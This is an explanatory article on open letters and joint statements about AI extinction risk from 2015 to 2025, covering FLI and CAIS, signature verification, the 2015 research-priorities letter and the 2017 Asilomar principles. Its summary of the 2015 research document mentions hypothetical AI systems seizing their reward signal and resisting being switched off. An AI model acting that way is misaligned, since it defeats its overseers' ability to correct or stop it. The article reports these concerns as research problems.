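# Open letters and joint statements on AI extinction risk, 2015 to 2025

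## What the letters are and how signatures are collected

Open letters and joint statements on AI extinction risk are short public texts in which researchers, company heads and other public figures warn about advanced artificial intelligence. An open letter addresses a particular group or the world at large, and people endorse it by adding their names. A joint statement is shorter, often one sentence, and the organiser publishes it with a list of endorsers. People who endorse either kind of text are called signatories. Five of these texts came out between January 2015 and October 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised four, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the other, a single sentence released in May 2023. Both are American non-profits.

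The signatories' names matter at least as much as the wording. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. A researcher who worries in private and assumes that colleagues would find the worry eccentric can learn otherwise from the list. In his announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks hoped that the statement would bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can hold in public without embarrassment. FLI used nearly the same phrase about common knowledge in the preamble to its 2025 text.

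The organisers collect names to change what people are willing to say. A raw count of signatures is a poor measure of what experts believe, because nobody knows how many people could have signed.

### Terms

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Surveys of researchers often combine this with a second outcome, in which people survive but permanently and severely lose power over their own future, so survey figures and letters do not always refer to the same event. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, signed four of the five texts and may also have signed the fifth, the Asilomar principles. He has named two ways AI systems could harm people. One is misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the other is malicious use, where a person uses a working system against others.

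Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. This definition is close to the one in the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute's press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at most tasks, including mathematics, programming and writing, but failed at the rest would count as superintelligence only under the press release's definition.

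Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and FLI used that model as the threshold for its proposed pause.

### The two organisers

FLI was founded in 2014. The entry *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists five founders: the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The same five make up its board today, according to FLI's *Our people*. FLI gives grants to researchers, runs educational projects and lobbies the United Nations, the United States government and the European Union. It has also organised letters on autonomous weapons and nuclear arms. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards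 benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks.

Elon Musk's role is easy to overstate. He and Tallinn were early supporters of the institute, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), and Musk's money started FLI's first grant programme for AI safety research. *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Coulter, 2023), a Reuters report on the pause letter, at first named the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor. Reuters then corrected this to a major donor but kept "Musk-backed" in the headline.

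According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave FLI cryptocurrency in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values the gift at $665.8 million. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* says FLI raised about $500 million by selling the tokens; the lower figure probably reflects what the market would pay for so many at once. Buterin had expected FLI to raise no more than $10–25 million. In March 2026 he said he was no longer closely aligned with the institute, because it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. FLI says he has no role in its decisions.

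Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave FLI smaller sums of $100,000 to $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company that seeks to build AGI, including Musk's.

The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor provided 99% of revenue and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI held less than $6 million in assets at the end of that year, but it says most of its 2025 budget came from funds that function as an endowment. The Lightcone Foundation therefore probably holds much of what remains of Buterin's gift. If so, FLI can campaign for years without raising money, which protects it from donors' pressure but also means that its budget is not evidence of current public support. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025,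 more than half of it on grants to other charities and about an eighth on media and outreach.

CAIS works on a similar problem by somewhat different means. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes its mission as reducing societal-scale risk from AI through research, advocacy and "field-building", which in practice means bringing more people into AI safety work. CAIS has since become more specific about what it asks of governments. In 2026 it promised to deliver the signatures from Team Human's *#TeamHuman* to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. *#TeamHuman* is a mass sign-up led by popular video creators, and its text calls for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. People who signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 did not thereby agree to a slowdown, just as researchers who endorsed more safety research in 2015 did not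 endorse the prohibition that FLI sought ten years later.

### From draft to published list

The organiser begins with a draft, and its length can affect who signs. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) runs to several paragraphs and came with a separate document of research directions. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) number 23 and grew out of a conference. The 2023 CAIS statement has only 22 words, and the institute's October 2025 statement has about 30. A prospective signatory may object to any clause, so a short text can attract a wider range of signatories, but they endorse very little in particular.

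Before publishing a letter for the public to sign, the organiser privately recruits launch signatories, whose names the press reports first. On the day CAIS released its sentence, it named the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories in its press release and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. FLI's press release of October 2025 included prepared remarks from eleven signatories besides its own officers, among them Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Because organisers choose whom to approach, the first list reflects their contacts and their sense of who will impress readers.

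Reporters often receive a letter or statement under embargo, an agreement to hold the story until a set time. When the embargo lifts, many outlets publish at once, with headlines that name the launch signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is time-stamped 4:01 a.m. UTC on 22 October 2025, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests that an embargo lifted at midnight.

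When a letter is published, the organiser usually opens a form where anyone can ask to be added. The list can then grow very fast. The superintelligence statement had more than 800 signatories at release, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was advertising more than 15,000 by the end of the day. From then on, the total includes both people the organiser sought out and people who found the form themselves, and the second group soon outnumbers the first. The total may also include signatures collected by other campaigns. FLI's count for the superintelligence statement includes 5,000 from Ekō, a campaigning organisation that ran the same petition. plex (2025), whose forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* linked to both forms, thought Ekō's involved less checking.

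The last step is to verify that signatories are real and did sign, which matters because false signatures got onto the March 2023 letter. CAIS confirmed the signatories of its 2023 statement by email or through personal contact. For every signature it publishes, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now has the signer confirm an email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entry. FLI marks a name "verified" when its staff have been in direct contact with the person about the signature, or when the person has declared it at a publicly accessible web address. An announcement by Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, illustrates this kind of public confirmation. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reported that he had signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023.

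These checks vary widely in strength. An email confirmation shows that the signer controls an email account, which may not belong to the person named. Staff review should catch an implausible entry, such as a head of state with a free webmail address, but is less likely to catch a false entry for a lecturer nobody at FLI has heard of. Direct contact with the person named settles their identity. None of these checks shows why a person signed or how much of the text they agree with.

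### The five texts compared

The launch figures in the table come from press reports. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures on the pause letter on 29 March 2023. Digitalrosh's *Statement on AI Risk* reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the CAIS statement, but Digitalrosh is a minor website, so the figure deserves some caution. The October 2025 figure comes from The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaters urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The later totals come from the organisers. "Recursive self-improvement", in the second row, means AI systems designing their own successors, which in turn design better ones.

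| Text | Released | Organiser | What it asserts | What it asks for | Signatures at launch | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | January 2015 | FLI | AI is progressing steadily, with great potential benefits and some pitfalls | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | No reliable figure | 11,251 (2026) |
| Asilomar AI principles | January 2017 | FLI | Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth | Adherence to 23 principles, including strict controls on recursive self-improvement | No reliable figure | 5,720 (by early 2026) |
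| Pause letter | 29 March 2023 | FLI | AI labs are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 1,100 | 31,810 (by early 2026) |
| Statement on AI risk | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | AI poses a risk of extinction that belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war | Global priority for reducing that risk, with no specific measure | More than 350 | No total on CAIS's page |
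| Statement on superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | FLI | Companies are pursuing superintelligence, with dangers that range up to extinction | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 800 | 134,015 on FLI's main site (2026); 71,390 on the statement's own site (July 2026) |

The signature totals are less reliable than their precision suggests. FLI's two counters for the superintelligence statement differ by more than 60,000 names, so any figure for that statement needs the page and date it came from. The page for the 2015 letter has a counter at 11,251 above a sentence that gives the number as "over 8,000". The Asilomar page has a counter at 5,720 and, further down, a tally of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. In both cases, the text is probably older than the counter. The Asilomar tally is still useful because,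 unlike a single running total, it shows the proportion of researchers, who made up about a third of the names at that point.

Dates on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) pages need similar care, because they are often not the release dates. *FLI Open Letters* dates the January 2015 letter 28 October 2015 and the January 2017 principles 11 August 2017. The first of these dates cannot be right, because the same list has an entry for 19 June 2015 about a group of economists whom FLI's open letter had already inspired to write their own. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, a week before the press reported it, and FLI lists the superintelligence statement under 22 September 2025, a month early. The press release for that statement begins with "Today" but is now dated 27 March 2026.

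## The 2015 letter on research priorities

The first of the five texts asked only for more research. FLI published it on 11 January 2015. Famous people had been warning for several months that AI might end humanity, and much of the press took the letter for another such warning.

Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, traced the worry back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the name "intelligence explosion" to the runaway growth that recursive self-improvement might cause. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of such machines, and the subject reached the newspapers. That October Elon Musk likened AI to "summoning the demon" (repeated in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To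 Fend Off Killer Robot Armies*, 2015). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, he reasoned that a system in charge of its own development would redesign itself ever faster, and that slowly evolving humans could not keep up.

Neither Musk nor Hawking did AI research. The field's professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. Its subgroup on loss of control reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but wanted more research on unexpected behaviour in complex systems.

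### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI brought people worried about AI together with AI researchers in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put attendance at roughly 70 researchers. FLI invited no journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's statements without permission. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four themes: the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The speakers at the third session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman and Musk. In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) found it remarkable that someone as prominent as Musk had addressed a conference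 on AI ethics, until then a subject for obscure academics. In Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, FLI's Anthony Aguirre later remembered the mood as positive and collegial.

The organisers had recruited people from the field to their scientific committee of eleven, including the three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's research director Peter Norvig and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel. All eleven signed the letter that came out six days after the conference closed.

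### What the letter says

The first two of the letter's four paragraphs describe a field focused on building "intelligent agents", systems that perceive and act, and its success with speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles and translation. According to the letter, as these techniques leave the laboratory, small improvements become worth large sums, which attracts more investment. The letter describes the potential benefits as "huge" and an end to disease and poverty as "not unfathomable".

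The letter mentions the dangers of AI in a single phrase, saying that research should reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not specify the pitfalls, and the words "extinction", "risk" and "superintelligence" do not appear. It comes closest to criticism when it says that AI research has so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning methods that work equally well for any goal. The signatories therefore recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explain in one sentence: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

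The letter claims a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. This does not show that experts agreed in 2015 on the danger of AI.

### The research document

Only the attachment explains the pitfalls, in about eight pages of text with a long bibliography. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drafted it, and many of the conference's participants commented. Over half of it concerns problems that were already close in 2015.

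Some of the priorities concern economics and law. The drafters asked which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what governments should do for the people who lose them. They also asked who is liable when a driverless car causes harm. They observed that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Other questions were whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law and whether "autonomy" could be defined precisely enough to ban them.

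The computer science comes under four headings, three of which the drafters explained with a question an engineer might ask.

- **Verification** ("Did I build the system right?") means proving that a system has certain formal properties. The example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations.
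- **Validity** ("Did I build the right system?") concerns systems that meet their specification and still behave badly. A robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and collect it again for ever. Its designer should have asked for a clean floor.
- **Security** means stopping outsiders from manipulating a system. The drafters pointed to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and to a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that aimed to build hardware and software together so as to prevent bugs of that kind.
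- **Control** ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?") means keeping people able to intervene once a system is running. The test case is a car that has to hand the driving back to a human.

The first two headings are connected because a verification theorem can be true and still give no protection. Such a theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", but φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may not be what anyone wanted. The vacuum cleaner has the second problem, and no proof can catch it because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check ψ against.

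The long-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", about three pages, applies the same four headings to machines that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks. It does not predict such machines, but argues that few researchers would confidently call their probability negligible, and recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. It argues that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as home insurance makes sense although most houses never burn down. The comparison is incomplete because a fire is itself the harm, whereas the probability in the document is that researchers succeed in building such machines. The reader has to supply the chance that success turns out badly.

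"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document accompanying the letter, describes more specific problems than the letter does. On verification, a system that rewrites itself would need assurance about its successors, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot simply prove the consistency of another system that reasons the same way. On validity, a very capable system that learns from rewards might seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. On security, the document suggests research on "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. On control, it notes that a system choosing the best way to finish a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not then finish. It calls systems that lack this tendency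 "corrigible". The document comes closest to discussing extinction when it quotes Horvitz's plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, in which he asks whether superintelligences that ignore human wishes could "threaten humanity".

### Who signed

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had helped to fund the conference, and its three founders signed the Future of Life Institute letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on the day of release. Anyone could sign, and The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* soon reported hundreds of signatures. The AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue, noting that nearly 7,000 people had signed, a total that reached 11,251 by 2026. According to the magazine, the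 7,000 included filmmakers, health-care workers and futurists as well as computer scientists, but nobody published a breakdown.

The names at the top of the list are more informative than the total number of signatures. Russell comes first, followed by Tom Dietterich, who was then president of the AAAI, and Horvitz. Norvig, the DeepMind founders, Hawking, Musk and Bostrom also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Another signatory was Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI.

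Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later refused to sign stronger texts, signed this one. He is eleventh on the Future of Life Institute's page, just ahead of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The early names seem unlikely to be in order of signing, although the editor of *AI Magazine* wrote that they are, because the list opens with eminent professors and puts Tegmark, one of the drafters, about a hundredth. CSER's notice mentions none of the three, so they may have signed a little after release. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* named LeCun when the list had just passed 1,000 names, and Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, included CIO in a roundup of press coverage on 1 February.

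Unusually, the share of people who signed this letter can also be roughly estimated. FLI's caption to the conference photograph names 79 people, and 64 of them appear among the 112 early signatories in *AI Magazine*. The others include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who gave a talk on creating human-level AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They may have signed later, or not wanted to sign anything. Four in five is a high rate, but these people were willing to travel to Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety, so the rate cannot be generalized to the whole field.

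### How the press reported it

Statt (2015) opened CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind. The story's headline misrepresented the letter. The BBC reported in its headline that experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research, although they had asked for more of it. Gorey (2015) used a picture of the Terminator in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity*, but conceded that FLI had not put things so dramatically.

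Reporters linked the letter to human extinction because Hawking and Musk had signed it. Both men had talked about the end of humanity within the previous three months, and stories about the letter quoted those earlier remarks, although the letter itself contained nothing similar. Coverage that kept to the text was less dramatic and more accurate. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety* (2015) described a call for a renewed focus on safety and ethics, and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, despite its headline, reported that the signatories did not want a ban.

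Several signatories objected to the press coverage. Selman, who had contributed to both texts, told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to counter the press's fixation on superintelligence, which was "not that big of a worry for us". FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna was alarmed that reporters wrote about almost nothing else. Two months later, in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, LeCun called human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. Bengio, who later signed the 2023 and 2025 texts, said people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering", which might drive away students and investors or even lead someone to attack researchers.

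The complaint described the letter accurately but was a little unfair to the reporters. FLI existed to reduce existential risks, had given a whole session to the intelligence explosion and had included superintelligence in the research document. It had also just received $10 million from Musk. Popular Science itself had to add an update within days, admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence.

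### The grants

Musk made his pledge on 15 January, four days after the letter, and gave the signatures as his reason. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The signatures can hardly have been his only reason, since he had been warning about AI for months and had spoken at the conference. The headlines followed the pattern of earlier coverage, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

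FLI opened applications on 22 January. A notice in Communications of the ACM offered about $6 million in this first round, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000, for work on making AI more robust or beneficial and explicitly not more capable. About 300 applicants requested some $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015), and reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) listed among them three projects on learning human preferences from behaviour, one on systems that explain their decisions, and Dietterich's work on systems that notice when a situation is new to them. The largest award, $1.5 million according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save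 world from evil AI*, went to a policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that a small grant of $49,310 kept AI Impacts going for another year. AI Impacts later surveyed AI researchers about the risks.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the $7 million and regarded the round as the first formal call for proposals in AI safety. Its staff, advised by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, mostly liked the proposals but published some reservations. They found fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI had led them to expect. Advice to finalists to ask for less than $100,000 may have deterred good applicants from leading institutions, which may be why deep learning was under-represented. This was unfortunate because deep learning is the technique behind the systems that the later letters were about.

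### What a signature committed people to

In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz, the second and third names on the list of signatories, wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that the people warning about human survival came mostly from outside computer science. They argued that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what was known about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They still wanted computer scientists to investigate loss of control, however slight and remote the danger might seem, but they put bugs, cyberattacks and misunderstood instructions first. Yudkowsky had signed the same letter, and signing it did not require any of them to change their views.

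The letter also restricted nobody's work. It asked for more money for the signatories' own field, and Russell, Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, another early signatory, later received some of it. Signing is therefore weak evidence of how worried the signatories were. It is better evidence that leading researchers in universities and companies were willing to be seen treating the control of very capable machines as a proper subject for research. That view was contested. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think-tank, argued that such research was unnecessary and might cost the field its funding, and it called the people promoting it Luddites.

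Russell and Tegmark answered that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda, a count that combined the signatures on this letter with those on a second letter against autonomous weapons. They wrote that the aim was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure that it could continue. Since Tegmark, FLI's president, said the 2015 signers were not asking for a slowdown, their signatures cannot count as early support for the pause that FLI proposed in 2023.

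## The 2017 Asilomar principles

Two years after its Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a second, larger one at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the aim was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", for AI. The guests settled on 23 principles. The text that people signed mentions superintelligence and existential risks, neither of which the 2015 letter had mentioned.

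### The conference

The conference ran from the evening of 5 January 2017 to lunchtime on 8 January, straight after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 157 attendees, one of them identified only by a question mark, but omits Demis Hassabis, who gave a talk. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors.

The first day dealt mostly with jobs and the economy. A morning on human-level AI followed, with talks by Hassabis and LeCun, then an afternoon on superintelligence, with a panel that included Musk, Bostrom and Russell. The last morning covered law, policy and ethics. Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, saw a tactic in this order. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he joked that researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment and just happened to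 be nearby when Musk discussed superintelligence. He reported that one of the best-received talks was about breaking the taboo on AI safety research. The speaker described a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was also studying it in secret.

The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and Dario Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI. Both later headed frontier AI companies. Many guests did not work on AI, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

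### Drafting and voting

FLI's staff compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and threats, then merged those that overlapped. Before the conference, they surveyed the participants, who suggested improvements and further principles, and they revised the list heavily in response.

At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list. They added several principles, improved others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all attendees on every version and kept a principle only if at least 90% supported it.

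FLI's account doesn't give the number of people who answered this final survey, so the 90% could be a share of everyone present or only of those who replied. It also omits the versions that failed, which would show where the participants disagreed. FLI has edited the account, which is dated 18 January 2017 but now describes the principles as having "since become" some of the most influential of their kind. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) still records the organisers' original hope that the principles would serve as "aspirational goals".

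Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. Alexander's group, led by a Harvard philosophy professor, calmly reasoned its way to what seemed the right answers, but he heard that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows". He found this funny because he thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes". As in Puerto Rico, FLI discouraged participants from repeating who had said what, so there is little public record of who objected to which principle.

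### The 23 principles

FLI sorted the principles into three groups. The five under "research issues" make beneficial intelligence the field's goal and call for safety funding, contact with policymakers and a culture of trust among developers. Under one, race avoidance, teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

"Ethics and values" has thirteen principles. Several concern systems that already existed in 2017. Under these, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm, control the data they generate, and get an explanation when a machine takes part in a court's decision. Others concern the sharing of wealth, human control over which decisions to delegate, and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

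The last five principles, under "longer-term issues", are the ones that bear on extinction. Their wording allowed people with opposed forecasts to agree to them.

Under the capability caution principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them. Someone who expects superintelligence within decades can sign this, as can someone who thinks it is centuries away but cannot prove it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared the principle to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He argued that people who prepare for maximally capable AI will still be well prepared if AI turns out to be less capable. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also signed. He agreed with the sentence because he dislikes unjustified assumptions, but it bothered him that it seemed to imply superhuman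 AI was coming very soon. His concern was reasonable, since the principle has no matching warning against assuming that progress will be fast. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI than about "Skynet", the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.

The importance principle states that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should give it the care and resources such a change would warrant. The principle gives no date or probability, and it leaves open whether the change would be good or bad. A sceptic therefore only has to agree that such a change is possible.

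The risks principle is the only one that mentions existential risks. It calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, and each signatory has to supply the probability. If a signatory puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10%, the expected toll among the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 is 750 million deaths, and hardly any effort would be too great. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%. At that probability, the expected toll is 75 deaths. Two people with these estimates could both sign the principle and differ ten-million-fold over how much effort it requires.

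Lin worried about the opposite mistake of spending too much to prevent very unlikely harms. If a harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a minuscule probability gives an enormous number, which could be used to justify almost any expense. He thought "commensurate" left open whether to go by the probability, the damage or the two multiplied together.

The principle on recursive self-improvement is that systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Someone who thinks such growth is impossible can agree, because they would expect the rule never to apply. Participants at Asilomar disagreed on this point, and the grant-holders' workshop there had included a panel on whether self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. The drafters did not specify the measures or who should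 impose them.

The common good principle would allow people to develop superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, not just one country or organisation. It limits how people may build superintelligence but takes no position on whether they can or should. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of the principles, and expected everyone to recommend their own ethics as the shared one.

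### What 90% support shows

FLI dropped every principle that fell below 90% support, so the final list was bound to have at least that much, whatever the participants believed. Choosing among rival versions had a similar effect because it favoured the wording that the fewest people objected to. The approval of principles mentioning existential risk and superintelligence is more informative, because LeCun, Weld and other doubters attended the conference.

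The 90% threshold also applies to each principle separately. If all 157 people on the list voted, a principle needed 142 votes, so up to 15 people could reject it. The five longer-term principles could therefore have received up to 75 rejections in total. If each rejection came from a different person, only 82 people, just over half, supported all five. All 23 principles together could have received up to 345 rejections, enough for every participant to have rejected two. The people who rejected different principles probably overlapped a lot, because someone who dislikes one principle about superintelligence is likely to dislike the others, but FLI's figure doesn't show how much. If only 100 people answered the survey, 90 votes were enough, which is 57% of the list.

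Drawing conclusions about the whole field is harder still, because FLI chose the guests. Nine of the 157 were local organisers, and another 25 gave talks at the workshop as winners of FLI grants. More than a fifth of the people on the list had therefore helped run the event or received money from its host. According to Alexander, the participants were mostly American and European, and they realised during the conference that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Roughly nine in ten members of this group, some of whom had no technical training, could accept certain statements. The vote does not measure support among AI researchers who did not attend.

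Alexander thought the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

### Who signed

After the conference, FLI opened the principles to public signature. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported over 1,500 signatories as of 31 January. Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300, of whom 880 were AI or robotics researchers. The total of 5,720 consists of 1,797 such researchers and 3,923 others, so the researchers' share fell from 38% to 31% as the list grew.

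Hawking, Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, then at Google, signed the principles. The Future of Life Institute also quotes Bengio as a signatory, so he signed all five texts. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI labs and LeCun, who is sceptical of existential risk, agreed to the principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, reported that its staff had signed too. Few groups were more worried about superintelligence than MIRI, whose director had debated with LeCun on a panel at the conference.

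Lin said he signed because he saw FLI's list as a useful consolidation of guidelines that Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had each published, a reason that had little to do with extinction.

### Hibbard's refusal

Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and ethics, had been a guest in Puerto Rico, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) explained why he would not sign. Two of the principles call for transparency, one when a system causes harm and the other when it takes part in a judicial decision. Hibbard considered this much too narrow and wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, because many of its effects would be too subtle for people to notice. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites"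 to interpret vague phrases about human values and the health of society. For example, a right to control one's own data is less useful to someone who does not know what a system does with that data.

He anticipated two objections. The first was that disclosure would help malicious developers. He replied that they would lack data more than algorithms, and that governments could detect their systems by the electricity, processors and network traffic they used. The second concerned competition, and he replied that the stakes for humanity were higher. His first answer depends partly on an estimate by Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so, which may still be enough to decide a close race.

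Still, Hibbard was right that the principles contain no general commitment to openness. The closest is the principle on research culture, which encourages transparency among researchers and developers but gives the public no right to information. Aguirre told Gizmodo that openness was an important and difficult issue, and that he hoped the Partnership on AI, an industry group, would make sharing information worth the competitive disadvantage. He was talking about companies sharing with one another, which does not answer Hibbard's objection. Hibbard agreed that AI would profoundly alter human life, so his absence from the list is not a sign that he doubted it.

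### Later use

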